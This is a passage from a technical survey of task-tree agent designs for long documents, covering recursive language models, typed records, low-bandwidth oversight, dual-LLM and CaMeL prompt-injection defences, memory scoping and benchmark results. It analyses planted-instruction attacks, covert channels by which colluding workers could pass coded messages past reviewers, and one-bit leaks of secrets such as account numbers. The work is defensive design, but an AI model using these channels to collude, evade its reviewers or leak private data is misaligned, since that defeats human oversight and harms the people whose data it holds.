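| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

On the first two tests, most of the gain came from moving the input out of the context. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 0% on BrowseComp-Plus with the documents in its prompt and 94% with the documents in a file, slightly better than any RLM. Sub-calls made a clear difference on the two tests that require attention to almost every line. But those tests are small, and the two-point difference between depths 1 and 3 on OOLONG amounts to a single task.

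The typical RLM run cost less than a typical run of GPT-5 alone, but a few expensive runs in which the model struggled raised the RLM average above that. With Qwen3-Coder, greater recursion depth often lowered scores. Its CodeQA score fell from 66% at depth 0 to 44% at depth 3, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to errors in the code it wrote. They also had to warn it against making too many sub-calls, because it would otherwise make thousands on basic tasks.

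*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the work with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. A recursion depth of 1 improved accuracy on complex tasks, but a depth of 2 reduced it. Using an RLM at all for simple lookups also reduced accuracy. In one comparison, the running time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones probably write better code.

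### Can the model overwrite its input?

An RLM can overwrite its input, so the RLM results don't come from a strictly read-only input. The input is stored in an ordinary variable called `context`, and an example on the RLM documentation's *REPL Environments* page assigns new text to it. According to the documentation's *LocalREPL* page, the default setup blocks a few risky commands but not assignment, and it permits the command that opens files. *LACUNA* (2026), which proposes a rival design, points out that an RLM also runs the model's code without checking it first, so code that fails halfway can leave the stored variables inconsistent.

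At depth 1, only the root writes code. The other workers receive and return text, so they can't access the input directly. Whether they stay isolated from one another depends on the program the root writes. In one example from the standard instructions, separate calls read separate chunks and a final call combines their answers, which keeps the readers isolated. In another example, the call that reads the last section of a book also receives notes from earlier calls, as in Ought's series of fifteen-minute workers. At greater depths, several workers run code, and in the default setup that code can access the host computer's files, so the workers could leave notes for one another in those files.

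The RLM repository's *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)* page also describes an optional mode of the software that keeps earlier inputs and history for later requests. Information from one task can therefore carry over to the next.

A designer could make the store strictly read-only by keeping the frozen copy outside the Python session and taking every slice from it. The root could still save altered text under another name. *Recursive Language Models* doesn't test this change, but reading and searching don't require overwriting the original, so the loss should be small. Workers that write code also don't need to share variables. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes a language in which a program started by another doesn't inherit that program's variables and can't change them.

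*The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) went further and removed the model's freedom to write code. Its system, λ-RLM, also keeps the input outside the context, but an ordinary program splits it, filters the pieces and combines the answers with a small set of tested operations. The model reads only pieces that fit in its context. The input's length determines the number of calls. For example, if each piece can hold 8,000 tokens and each split makes four parts, a 128,000-token input needs two rounds of splitting, which produce 16 pieces.

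λ-RLM beat the standard RLM in 29 of 36 comparisons, which covered nine models and four tasks, and it ran three to four times faster. Average accuracy rose by up to 21.9 points for weak models and 18.6 for medium ones. Part of the gain may simply reflect how badly weak models write code, and the inputs were no longer than 128,000 tokens, far shorter than those in BrowseComp-Plus. Still, the result suggests that a fixed orchestrator can replace model-written control without a general loss of accuracy, at least on tasks whose structure the designer knows beforehand.

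### Finding a buried passage

Yang and colleagues' theorems about recursive models assume that the context is at least as long as the input. If the input is ten times as long as the context, the root can't read the input to divide it, and it can't copy the pieces into its calls.

In the second row of the results table, giving GPT-5 sub-calls while leaving the input in its context added nothing on CodeQA or BrowseComp-Plus. The RLM at depth 0, which had a stored input but no sub-calls, scored 58% on CodeQA and 88% on BrowseComp-Plus. A few lines of code can also send each of 1,000 documents to a separate reader, whereas a model that can't make calls from code has to write out every request itself.

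A model with access to the whole input may not read all of it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that having GPT-5-mini read a BrowseComp-Plus input once would cost between $1.50 and $2.75. The depth-1 RLM cost $0.99 on average, so it must usually have skipped much of the material, using searches to decide what to read. Searching works when the relevant passage contains a word the model thinks to look for. In the contract dispute, a search for "deadline" would miss a change request that never uses the word.

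### Putting the root problem before every subquestion

A worker that sees only its own subquestion may not know which facts matter to the larger question. If the head of branch B is asked when the supplier delivered, it has no reason to mention that the carrier collected the goods three weeks before they arrived. It might report both dates if it knew that the dispute was about lateness.

Yang and colleagues define a variant of their model in which the software shows the root problem at the start of all other contexts. Their SAT puzzles needed this because a partial assignment of values means little without the original puzzle. They also kept each subquestion beside its answer in the parent's context. In the basic version, the parent's context keeps only the answer, so a reviewer of the parent's step has to guess what the subquestion was.

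The text of the root problem is a read-only input like any other. Every worker gets the same fixed text, so siblings can't use it to communicate. But it takes up room in every context and exposes every worker to any bias it contains, such as the wrong suggestions that did less damage when Radhakrishnan and colleagues used separate contexts. If the buyer writes "We are sure the supplier was late; please confirm", the orchestrator shouldn't show that sentence to sixteen workers. It could leave out the buyer's opinion and ask them "Did the supplier break the contract?"

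### The whole input or slices?

Workers are easier to review when each sees only a slice of the input. If the twelve documents average five pages, a reviewer checking the worker that reads the warehouse receipt has about five pages to consider. If that worker could see every document, the reviewer would have to consider sixty pages, including the planted sentence.

But a worker that sees only a slice of the input can miss the passage that decides the case, such as the new definition of delivery in the buyer's change request (document 9). To see that the supplier was on time, someone has to combine documents from three branches: the delivery schedule for the deadline, the change request for the definition and the dispatch note for the collection date.

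A designer could start a worker for every combination of three documents, but this takes 220 workers for twelve documents and more than 166 million for a thousand. Giving each worker full access avoids the need for so many workers, but relies on a worker noticing one definition in sixty pages. Letting workers request documents shortens the review because the reviewer reads only what the worker fetched, but the reviewer can't tell from those pages that the worker should have requested document 9.

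One compromise is to use two passes. In the first, each reader answers yes or no to whether its document changes the meaning of a term, date or duty in another document. In the second, every worker receives its own slice and the frozen text of each document that got a "yes". The annex of definitions and the change request would then reach the worker that has the receipt. The first pass influences the second, but each reader contributes only one bit, and later workers read the document itself instead of somebody's summary.

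Someone can exploit this arrangement by planting text in a document. If the supplier's covering letter contains a sentence presented as the definition of "punctual delivery", the letter's reader may answer "yes", and the orchestrator will then send that sentence to all sixteen workers. A person should therefore check which documents the readers flagged, and who wrote them, before the second pass.

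## How far do typed records limit what one worker can tell another?

In the two-pass arrangement, each reader sends later workers only one bit, which is too little for most findings. A typed record can carry more, but the amount is still limited because the designer lists the fields and their permitted values before the work starts, and the orchestrator rejects anything else.

For example, a field called "date order", with the options "day first", "month first" and "not stated", can give the worker with the warehouse receipt the rule it needs to read the date stamp. Nobody can enter the branch head's suspicion or the supplier's planted sentence in that field.

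### Counting the permitted records

A *schema* lists the fields of a record and the values each may take. If it permits *N* different records, one record carries at most

bits = log₂ *N*

If the fields can take any combination of values, *N* is the product of the number of options in each field. Suppose a reader returns a verdict (breach, no breach or unclear), a clause number from 1 to 40 and a confidence score from 0 to 10. Then *N* = 3 × 40 × 11 = 1,320, and one record carries at most 10.4 bits. A free-text reply of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to 200 × log₂ 50,000, or about 3,120 bits, which is 300 times as much. Most of those token sequences are gibberish, and ordinary English carries far less, but a guaranteed cap has to count every sequence because nothing stops a worker from writing gibberish.

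Every difference the receiver can see adds to *N*. If the worker may leave any field blank, the number of possible records rises to 4 × 41 × 12 = 1,968, or 10.9 bits. If it may also write the three fields in any order, the six possible orders add another 2.6 bits. The orchestrator can remove the choice of order by reading the values and writing a new record in a fixed format. A record's arrival time can still act as a covert channel.

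On their own, some types don't limit how much one worker can tell another. An integer without a maximum can have any number of digits, and 940 digits hold as much information as the 200 free tokens. A list also needs a maximum length. A list of up to five clause numbers has 1 + 40 + 40² + … + 40⁵, or about 105 million, possible values, so it carries 26.6 bits.

Capacity also grows with the number of records. A worker that sends *k* records can send *k* × log₂ *N* bits, so six of the 10.4-bit records can hold a 16-digit bank account number from the payment record (document 12). If the root asks one reader twenty follow-up questions, it may receive 207 bits. A limit on each record therefore achieves little unless the orchestrator also limits how many records each worker sends.

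A record of about ten bits is too small to hold an argument, but it can select one of 1,320 messages whose meanings the sender and receiver already share. If the danger is that one worker persuades another, the lack of free text provides most of the protection. The number of bits matters more if the workers might be cooperating against their reviewer, or if one of them holds a secret.

### Small messages to protect an overseer

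By 2018, Christiano had arrived at the idea of keeping messages small while working on the training method in which copies of a model answer a person's sub-questions. He worried that some inputs, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a threat, might corrupt whoever read them. His essay *Universality and Security Amplification* defines an attack as "a sequence of messages which cause an agent to stop behaving cooperatively". In a large tree, one corrupted copy could pass the attack to others in its answers, and each added copy is another place where an attack could start. He wanted to combine many cooperative agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

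His proposal became known as *low-bandwidth oversight*. The overseer (the person, or a model trained to act as that person would) may read only inputs from a limited set. The set has to be small enough for researchers to check that nothing in it works as an attack. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, those sizes correspond to phrases of two words and about seven words.

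The 10.4-bit records from the contract dispute use up this allowance quickly:

| Records a worker receives | Possible combinations | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,320 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 1.7 million | 20.7 |
| 3 | 2.3 billion | 31.1 |
| 4 | 3.0 trillion | 41.5 |
| 10 | 1.6 × 10³¹ | 103.7 |

If the question is fixed, a tester could run a worker on all 1,320 versions of a single record and read the results. A branch head that receives four records has too many possible combinations to test this way, though its input is still far below the size Christiano thought probably unsafe.

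His restriction went further than typed records do in the contract dispute. There, the twelve readers still see whole pages, and the records protect only the branch heads and the root. Under low-bandwidth oversight, no worker reads a whole page. Each looks at a small piece and can pass larger pieces to other workers without looking at them, much as workers pass pointers in Hubinger's proof.

The worry was that low-bandwidth workers would be less skilled. Because the set of possible inputs is finite, someone could in principle write down the overseer's response to each one and replace the overseer with a lookup table. Anyone who doubts that a tree of lookup tables could do a task should therefore doubt that low-bandwidth workers could do it. People translate a sentence well partly because they see all of it and use knowledge they can't put into rules. Christiano accepted that the overseer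 would translate worse from fragments, and suggested that it could learn to safely use outside help, such as human translators.

He was more hopeful about recognising images. In a game he tried three times, two debaters argued about what a picture showed. They defended each claim with a simpler one, moving from "it's a cat" to its pointed ears to the angle between two lines, until the judge only had to look at a single pixel. He thought the honest debater could win quite easily, and took this to suggest that a tree of workers could classify images too. Three rounds are weak evidence, and the method is nothing like how a person sees a cat. People would first have to work out explicit rules for reasoning, and the model would learn those rules instead of learning to reason as people do.

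A critic of the scheme also objected that protecting each worker doesn't necessarily protect the whole system. Workers that pass pointers can simulate any computer, so a hostile input could in principle set up a harmful calculation in which each worker performs one harmless step. Limiting message size doesn't answer this objection, which is another form of the worry that people may be able to review each part of a system but not the whole.

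### Values a model can move but not read

Security researchers came to the same idea through a more immediate problem, *prompt injection*, in which a model follows an instruction hidden in a document or e-mail as if its user had given it. The supplier's planted sentence is an example. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that models will sometimes be fooled and ask how to arrange a system so that a fooled model can't trigger anything harmful.

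One of their designs is the *dual-LLM pattern*, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text and has no tools. When the quarantined model finds an e-mail address, for example, the orchestrator stores it as an *opaque variable* and gives the privileged model only the variable's name. The privileged model can address a message to that name, and the orchestrator fills in the e-mail address when it makes the call. The privileged model never reads the variable's contents, including anything else the quarantined model wrote there.

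In the simpler *map-reduce pattern*, a separate model reads each file and returns only a yes or no. If the task is to collect this month's invoices, a malicious file can at most be wrongly counted as an invoice, and its author could get the same result by sending a real one. The two-pass reading of the contract documents uses this pattern to flag documents, but then forwards the text of the flagged ones.

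CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, develops the dual-LLM pattern. The privileged model writes a complete program before the system opens any untrusted data. An ordinary software interpreter then runs the program and calls a quarantined model to read text and return values that fit a fixed schema. The interpreter tags each value with its source and permitted recipients, and checks the tags against a policy before every tool call. Hidden instructions can't add a step to the program, but they can still corrupt the values it works with. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, an assistant e-mails someone's schedule to their boss. The message goes to the right person but may have the wrong contents.

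Opaque variables work poorly when the next decision depends on their contents. A root worker that receives the arrival date as an opaque variable can put it in the final report but can't judge whether the delivery was late.

### Letting typed values through

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the pattern to handle such decisions. Its quarantined model may send the privileged one four types of value: integers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the designer has vetted. It can combine these into larger records and lists, but each list has a small maximum length. Free text can be passed only as an opaque variable. The design is meant to be safe because no value of these types can express a new instruction, even if an attacker has completely fooled the model that sends it.

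They built each of three agents with and without this protection.

**Shopping.** The agent had to find and buy products that matched 500 requests from WebShop, a simulated online shop. The quarantined model read the untrusted product reviews and gave each one two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supported the product and how relevant it was. Each review could therefore convey at most 6.9 bits. The privileged model saw only the number of reviews and the median of each score, so one dishonest review could rarely shift the result much.

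The agent scheduled meetings by e-mail for 100 pairs of simulated people. The quarantined model read the other person's messages and returned a list of time slots. The privileged model, which had the user's calendar, chose from those slots. The meeting description stayed in an opaque variable.

The agent repaired software from 180 bug reports in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems in public code. The quarantined model read the report and returned one of 52 bug categories, one of three repair sizes, and a list of suspicious passages. Each entry in the list consisted of a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles. A planner with a clean copy of the code used this record to write three plans in ordinary language. A quarantined judge that could see the report returned only the number of the best plan, and the privileged model carried out that plan.

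*Utility* is the share of tasks completed when nobody is attacking. *Attack success* is the share of attacked runs in which the agent followed the planted instructions. For shopping, it is measured only on products the agent had chosen reliably before the attack.

| Agent | Model | Utility without protection | Utility with protection | Attack success without | Attack success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
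| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

The small gains in the first two rows amount to three shopping instructions and one meeting, so the protection caused no measurable loss there. In bug fixing, it lost 42 of 123 successful repairs, about a third. Jacob and colleagues attribute this loss to the natural-language detail in real bug reports. A reporter may explain what the program should have done, which categories and line numbers can't convey. The protected agent also had a planner and a judge that the unprotected one lacked, so the typed record alone might have caused a larger loss.

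Each case tested only one planted text. The design gives a stronger reason to expect no attack to succeed, because the privileged model receives nothing the attacker wrote. Keeping the attacker's text out depends on details outside the four types. For example, the orchestrator replaces each file number with the file's name, so the names must come from a trusted copy of the code, not from the person who reported the bug.

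Typed records can still carry a fair amount of information from one worker to another. In a project with 1,000 files of 1,000 lines each, one suspicious passage can carry about 33 bits, and a record with five passages can carry about 170, which is more than the roughly 100 bits that correspond to Christiano's probably unsafe set. The types keep out instructions but leave ample room for a coded message between colluding models.

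Choosing the schema's fields also took considerable testing, and the team set aside 52 bug reports for development.

### Typed edits in place of dialogue

Records can also replace conversation among many workers that share one store. *PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents propose edits to a shared, structured document instead of ever writing messages to each other. An ordinary program called the kernel decides whether to accept the edits.

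A model called the Architect runs once, before any worker. From the user's request, it writes the schema, lists the fields that each worker may read and write, and sets the rules for which change wakes which worker. For each proposed edit, the kernel then:

1. checks the edit's format and whether this worker may change those fields;
2. applies the edit to a temporary copy;
3. checks the copy against the schema and any other rules;
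4. makes the change permanent, or logs the rejection and leaves the shared document alone.

A worker that gathers evidence can add an item, for instance, but can't mark a claim as verified.

Zhang and colleagues tested PatchBoard on ALFWorld, in which agents use text commands to do household tasks in a simulated home. They ran each of 126 games five times with the model Qwen-plus, allowing 20 steps per attempt. For comparison, they built one agent team with LangGraph, which organises agents into a fixed workflow, and another with Flock, whose agents work through a shared store.

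| System | Attempts that succeeded | Tokens per success | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchBoard | 533 of 630 (84.6%) | 45,500 | 38,500 |
| Flock | 388 of 630 (61.6%) | 64,200 | 39,500 |
| LangGraph | 194 of 630 (30.8%) | 368,300 | 113,400 |

PatchBoard, with typed edits, and Flock, with a shared store, used almost the same number of tokens per attempt. PatchBoard used fewer tokens per success (last column) almost entirely because it succeeded more often.

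Other comparisons suggest why PatchBoard succeeded more often. Shared stores of plain text, or of structured entries without the kernel's checks, solved fewer tasks. Removing typed edits more than doubled the tokens used per success. Letting workers see more of the shared document lowered the success rate about as much as removing typed edits did, and the tightest limit on what they could see gave the best results. Some of the benefit therefore comes from restricting what workers read, regardless of the format they write in.

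These results come from one model and one kind of task, whose state is easy to record as fields. Zhang and colleagues warn that software engineering or long documents may need richer schemas. They also note that a schema with too few fields can block useful work, while a permissive one weakens the separation between roles. Because a model writes the schema, someone should check it before the workers start.

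### Correct types, false values

PatchBoard's designers also tested what the checks miss. They introduced 200 faults of each type into PatchBoard and into the two simpler shared stores, and counted how often the fault entered the shared state:

| Fault | Plain store | Structured store | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly formed edit | 81% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong field or type | 76% | 18% | 0% |
| Edit the worker had no right to make | 68% | 52% | 0% |
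| False claim in the correct form | 70% | 66% | 43% |

On 240 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require facts from several documents, PatchBoard answered about as accurately as the systems it was compared with. In a separate test, the kernel blocked every fault that a program can recognise from an edit's form, but it accepted 86 of 200 false claims, because a false claim can satisfy every rule in the schema. Jacob and colleagues concede the same limit in their system, where someone can mislead the quarantined model into returning irrelevant or wrong values, which can damage the agent's work without giving it a new instruction.

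In the contract dispute, the planted sentence might lead the reader of the covering letter to report "no breach" with a score of 10. The root would then receive a valid record that doesn't show where the verdict came from. If the reader had copied the sentence into free text, a reviewer could have noticed it. Typed records therefore need a reference to their evidence, such as a document number and line, so that someone can check the value against the source.

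A schema can even make an honest worker report something false. If the worker reading the ambiguous receipt can enter only one date, it has to guess, and the root can't tell that it guessed. The designer can allow a list of possible dates or add an "ambiguous" option, though either lets the record carry a few more bits. Both fixes work only for difficulties that someone foresaw, and a changed definition of delivery might not be one of them.

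### A choice can reveal a secret

Typed values can also leak private information. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, analyses this with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Non-interference would be too strict a standard for many useful agents. An assistant that answers meeting requests, for example, has to reveal when its user is free. Dongol therefore compares each agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is *relatively secure* if, for every pair of secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂,

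an outsider can tell *s*₁ from *s*₂ using the agent ⇒ an outsider can tell *s*₁ from *s*₂ using the reference agent

The outsider may send the two agents different messages. This matters only if obeying hidden instructions reveals a distinction that the task would never reveal.

Three of the 25 small test agents are versions of the dual-LLM pattern. In each, the quarantined model reads an outsider's e-mail together with the user's private notes, and a later step in the plan sends something to the outsider.

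| Version | What the plan tries to send | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No tags | The quarantined model's reply | Leaks, because the reply can quote the notes |
| Tags on data | The same reply, which the monitor blocks because it was computed from private notes | Secure, but blocks honest replies too |
| Tags on data, with a choice | 1 or 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer | Leaks whether the notes have a particular value |

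In the last version, 1 and 0 are both public constants, so either one passes the tag check, but the plan leaks one bit through its choice of which to send. A true-or-false field would not help, since it can still carry that bit. With one bit per message, 54 messages could convey a 16-digit account number.

These tags correspond to CaMeL's normal mode. CaMeL also has a strict mode, which tags a value with the conditions that led to it as well as the data it came from. Strict mode is meant to close this channel, but Dongol leaves its analysis to future work. The secure result in the table also assumes that outsiders can't see blocked requests, because an error message that repeats a blocked reply would reveal its contents.

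Dongol's results qualify a claim by Jacob and colleagues, who let any information flow to the quarantined model because it can't choose actions. If the privileged model's visible actions depend on the quarantined model's answer, private data that the quarantined model has read can affect what an outsider sees. The scheduling agent built by Jacob and colleagues avoids much of this danger because the model that reads the outsider's e-mail never receives the user's calendar. In a task tree, the worker that reads the supplier's letter likewise should not read the buyer's bank details.

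Relative security does not measure how much leaks. Suppose a task lets an outsider guess a secret and learn only whether the guess was right, so each run of the reference agent reveals one bit. An agent that obeyed an instruction to send the whole secret would still be relatively secure, because for any two secrets there is a guess that distinguishes them. Dongol offers a stricter definition that rejects this agent, but does not cover general measures of how much leaks or systems of several agents. A designer therefore needs to count the bits as well as prove relative security.

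The analysis also shows that if nothing entering a model's context can act as an instruction, the agent takes exactly the same steps as the reference agent and is relatively secure under any plan. A typed interface is one way to meet that condition. But the guarantee covers only instructions to the model that uses the values, so the quarantined model can still return the wrong values.

### The comment field

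The bug-fixing agent lost a third of its successful repairs, which is a strong incentive to add a comment field for anything the schema left out. But a 20-token comment can carry 312 bits, as much as thirty of the 10.4-bit records, and it lets the planted sentence back in. A program can confirm that the field contains text of the right length, but not that the text is harmless. The same applies to any schema in which a claim or a piece of evidence has to be in words.

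Replacing the comment with a reference to a passage in the frozen documents stops a worker from adding its own words, but the document's author can still get a message to any worker that opens the passage. That may be acceptable for the buyer's change request, but not for the supplier's covering letter.

A comment can also be passed as an opaque variable. The orchestrator attaches it to the record, no other worker reads it, and it appears only in the final report to the buyer. The worker that reads the change request could then tell the buyer that the definition of delivery had changed. The root would still find a breach, so the buyer would have to notice that the comment contradicts the verdict.

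## What does it cost to confine memory to one branch of the task tree?

Typed records limit how much a worker can tell others, while subtree scope limits who can read what it writes. Workers in branch B may write to each other as freely as the designer allows, but workers in branches A and C can't read any of it. Workers in different branches may therefore repeat each other's work, miss each other's discoveries, or make incompatible assumptions.

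### Three versions of the rule

If each memory store belongs to one worker in the task tree, the rule is that only that worker and its descendants may read or write it. In the contract dispute, the head of branch B and its four readers can use a store that belongs to that head, but the other eleven workers cannot. All sixteen workers could use a store that belonged to the root, so the branches stay separate only if the root has no store that workers can write to.

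Designers apply the rule in three ways:

- *Question only*: a child sees its question, the material that comes with it, and the answers from any children of its own.
- *Inherited context*: a child starts with a copy of everything in its parent's context, followed by its question.
- *Branch workspace*: the workers in one branch read and write a common store, which belongs to the branch head.

The worker's warehouse receipt is stamped "02/03". If the worker sees only the receipt and a request for the arrival date, it should report both possible dates.

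With inherited context, the reader also sees whatever the head of branch B has seen. If the root included the rule about dates in its question to branch B, the reader can use it to settle the matter. If the root also copied in the buyer's opinion that the supplier was late, the reader sees that too.

With a branch workspace, the reader can read the other readers' notes in branch B. A note that the inspectors examined the goods on 3 March would suggest that they arrived on 2 March. But those notes may contain a mistake, and the reader still can't see the rule about dates, which is in branch A.

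| | Question only | Inherited context | Branch workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a reviewer must read | The question and one document | Those, and everything the parent had seen | Those, and the workspace as it stood at each look |
| Influence between readers in branch B | None, if the head writes all its questions first | None between readers that start together, but later ones see earlier answers | Unlimited |
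| Influence between branches A and B | None, if the root writes all its questions first | None if they start together | None directly |
| What passes upward | The answer | The answer | The head can read the whole workspace, and the root gets only the head's answer |

All three versions let a branch send its parent an answer of any length, so bounded communication needs a separate cap. The first two versions preserve integrity and attribution because the workers share no entries they could edit and the orchestrator delivers every message. A branch workspace preserves them only if it is an append-only log whose entries the orchestrator labels.

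### How a parent carries information between its children

None of these versions stops a parent from passing on what it has learned. Let *c* be the root's context before any branch reports, and let *R*<sub>A</sub> be branch A's answer. If the root waits for that answer before it writes branch B's question, then

*Q*<sub>B</sub> = *root*(*c*, *R*<sub>A</sub>)

Suppose branch A's answer includes the remark that the supplier "looks to be in breach". The root might then ask branch B "How late were the goods?" instead of "When did the goods arrive?" Branch B hasn't read branch A's notes, but its question already assumes branch A's conclusion.

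The root can prevent this by writing all its questions before it reads any answers. Each question then depends only on *c*, which contains nothing from branch A. But the rule about dates can't reach branch B in that round either.

If the root writes its questions in sequence, the size of branch A's answer limits how much it can influence branch B. With *c* and the root's random choices fixed, each possible answer from branch A leads to exactly one question for branch B. If branch A can give *N* different answers, branch B can receive at most *N* different questions, so a question of any length carries at most log₂ *N* bits from branch A. This limit is 10.4 bits for the 1,320 possible records described earlier and about 3,120 bits for a free-text answer of 200 tokens. Over *r* rounds, the limit is *r* times as high.

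Inherited context makes the parent's wording less important, because once branch A's answer is in the root's context, any child the root starts afterwards gets a word-for-word copy of that answer.

### Systems whose children see only their question

*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system close to the question-only version. A *harness* is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, files and instructions. In the recursive language models described earlier, most sub-calls were model calls without tools. In the harness system, every child is a complete agent that can search files, run code and start its own children, down to a default depth of three.

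The parent writes a script that starts the children in parallel. For a document with 1,772 entries, the script might start one child per entry or one per group of entries. Each child receives its entries, some relevant excerpts and instructions about format. It works in its own workspace, cannot communicate with its siblings, and returns a structured record.

The children all write their results to one output file, which the parent reads when they finish. To keep the children isolated, a designer should let them append to that file but not read it.

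Lumer and colleagues tested the system on 199 tasks from OOLONG, with documents of 1,000 to 4 million tokens. It scored 81.4% with GPT-5 and 89.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared the GPT-5 score with results from an earlier study that also used GPT-5, in which the coding agent Codex scored 71.8%, a recursive language model scored 64.4%, and the model with the whole document in its context scored 59.2%.

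It is hard to tell how much isolation contributed to this gain, because the children also had tools, a planning step and separate model calls for small groups of entries. Lumer and colleagues didn't remove any of these to measure its effect, and they give no token counts. With GPT-5, the system averaged about 94% on documents of up to 64,000 tokens and about 66% on longer ones. They claim it beats Codex even at 4 million tokens, but it scored 66.7% there, and the 71.8% for Codex is an average over all lengths.

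*LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) leaves even less to the model. Its coding agent, Volt, has a tool that applies one instruction to every item in a list. The software sends each item to a separate model call, checks the answer against a schema, and retries if the answer doesn't fit. No call receives another item or its answer.

On OOLONG tasks from 8,000 to a million tokens, Volt scored 74.8 overall and Claude Code scored 70.3. Both used Claude Opus 4.6 as the main model and Claude Haiku 4.5 for small subtasks. Opus 4.6 without either agent scored about 46. Claude Code was slightly ahead at the two shortest lengths, and Volt's largest lead was 12.6 points, at 512,000 tokens. These scores leave out tasks on which the model recognised the test data. Including those tasks reduces Volt's overall lead from 4.5 points to 2.3.

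The tests again don't isolate the effect of separate contexts, because Volt's software also handles the loop, the retries and the format checks, which Claude Code's model has to arrange itself. Ehrlich and Blackman don't report token use.

### A narrower task is not a narrower view

LCM also has a rule that sounds like subtree scope but restricts delegation. A child delegating to another must state which part of its work it is handing over and which it is keeping. If it would keep nothing, the software rejects the request. The head of branch B could delegate the receipt and keep the comparison of dates, but it couldn't hand its whole question to a copy of itself.

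Ehrlich and Blackman say this rule guarantees that delegation eventually ends, and they saw no runaway delegation in their tests. The guarantee is weaker than they suggest, because a child could keep only a trivial task, such as checking the spelling, each time it delegates. The rule also doesn't apply when a child splits its work into parallel tasks, and each of those could split again.

The rule doesn't restrict what a child can read. In LCM, children can search the session's full message history, which should include results that earlier children returned. They can also expand old summaries into the original messages, which the main agent can't do. So a child with a very small task may be able to read more of the session than its parent can.

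### Branches that inherit part of the main context

*HyMem* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that falls between the question-only and inherited versions. A planner model keeps the main context and delegates two kinds of work. For a search or other tool use, a worker gets an instruction and some stored advice about the tools. For a harder subtask, the planner opens an isolated reasoning session. That session gets a selection of the planner's recent history and three stored memories, which cover facts and completed milestones, current goals, and the advice about tools.

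A reasoning session returns its conclusion, supporting facts, sources, assumptions and confidence. The software then discards its working. Wang and colleagues express the intended limit in terms of information. If *X* is the working, *R* the returned result and *C* the planner's next context, then

*I*(*C*; *X* | *R*) ≈ 0

Once the result is known, the working should give no further information about what the planner sees next. The design is meant to ensure this, but the effect was not measured.

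A gap in the design means that information a session left out of its answer can reach later sessions through the three memories. The software periodically rewrites these memories, and the inputs include the histories of earlier sessions. In the contract dispute, branch A's suspicion could reach branch B this way even if branch A's formal answer never mentioned it.

Wang and colleagues compared HyMem with ReAct, a common setup in which one agent alternates between reasoning and tool calls in a single growing context. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants. The BrowseComp-Plus sample had 150 questions, split equally among three difficulty levels.

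| Model and test | ReAct | HyMem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4, GAIA | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4, BrowseComp-Plus | 56.6% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4, hardest third of BrowseComp-Plus | 14.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, GAIA | 11.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, BrowseComp-Plus | 32.0% | 25.3% |

The last row suggests that a weaker model may not follow the system's format well enough to benefit. Splitting work among separate contexts didn't always help DeepSeek-V4 either. THREAD, an older system whose children start their own children, scored 35.4% on GAIA and 26.7% on BrowseComp-Plus, well below ReAct on both.

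HyMem's ablations, which removed one part of the system at a time, compare isolated reasoning with stored memories. On BrowseComp-Plus, the score fell from 63% to 58% without isolated reasoning, and to 54% without the stored memories. On GAIA with Qwen3-32B, removing either part cut the score from 32% to 13.4%. The memories shared between sessions therefore helped at least as much as the isolation. But the planner also uses the memories to keep track of its own progress, so the ablation doesn't show how much the sessions gained from one another. Wang and colleagues describe HyMem's total token use as comparable to that of the other systems. HyMem kept the planner's context short by moving text elsewhere.

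### Hiding finished work without starting another worker

A parent can hide a subtask's working from later steps without giving the subtask to a separate worker. *Spine* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets one coding agent mark where a subtask begins and ends. While the subtask is open, the agent sees the subtask's steps and everything in the unfinished tasks above it. When the agent closes the subtask, the software replaces those steps with a short result, such as "targeted crates compile". This resembles PENCIL's deletion rule, except that the full record stays in a stored tree.

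The agent can also delegate a subtask to a child agent, which gets a copy of the parent's context with its task added at the end. Children that start together see the same copy, but a child that starts later also sees what earlier children returned. Copying a context of 20,000 tokens to twelve children adds 240,000 tokens of input. Because every copy begins with the same text, a server can process that text once and reuse the computation. This reduces the bill, but a reviewer still has just as much to read.

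Xiang and colleagues tested Spine with GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Milestone, in which an agent must make 98 dependent updates to seven software projects. They compared it with four other ways of managing context, all running inside Codex. The score reflects both how much of the new functionality works and how much of the old functionality the agent preserved.

| Method | Score | Updates completed | Total tokens (millions) | Average input per request (tokens) | Cost |
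|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, with its own summaries | 38.1% | 14 | 1,072 | 131,200 | $681 |
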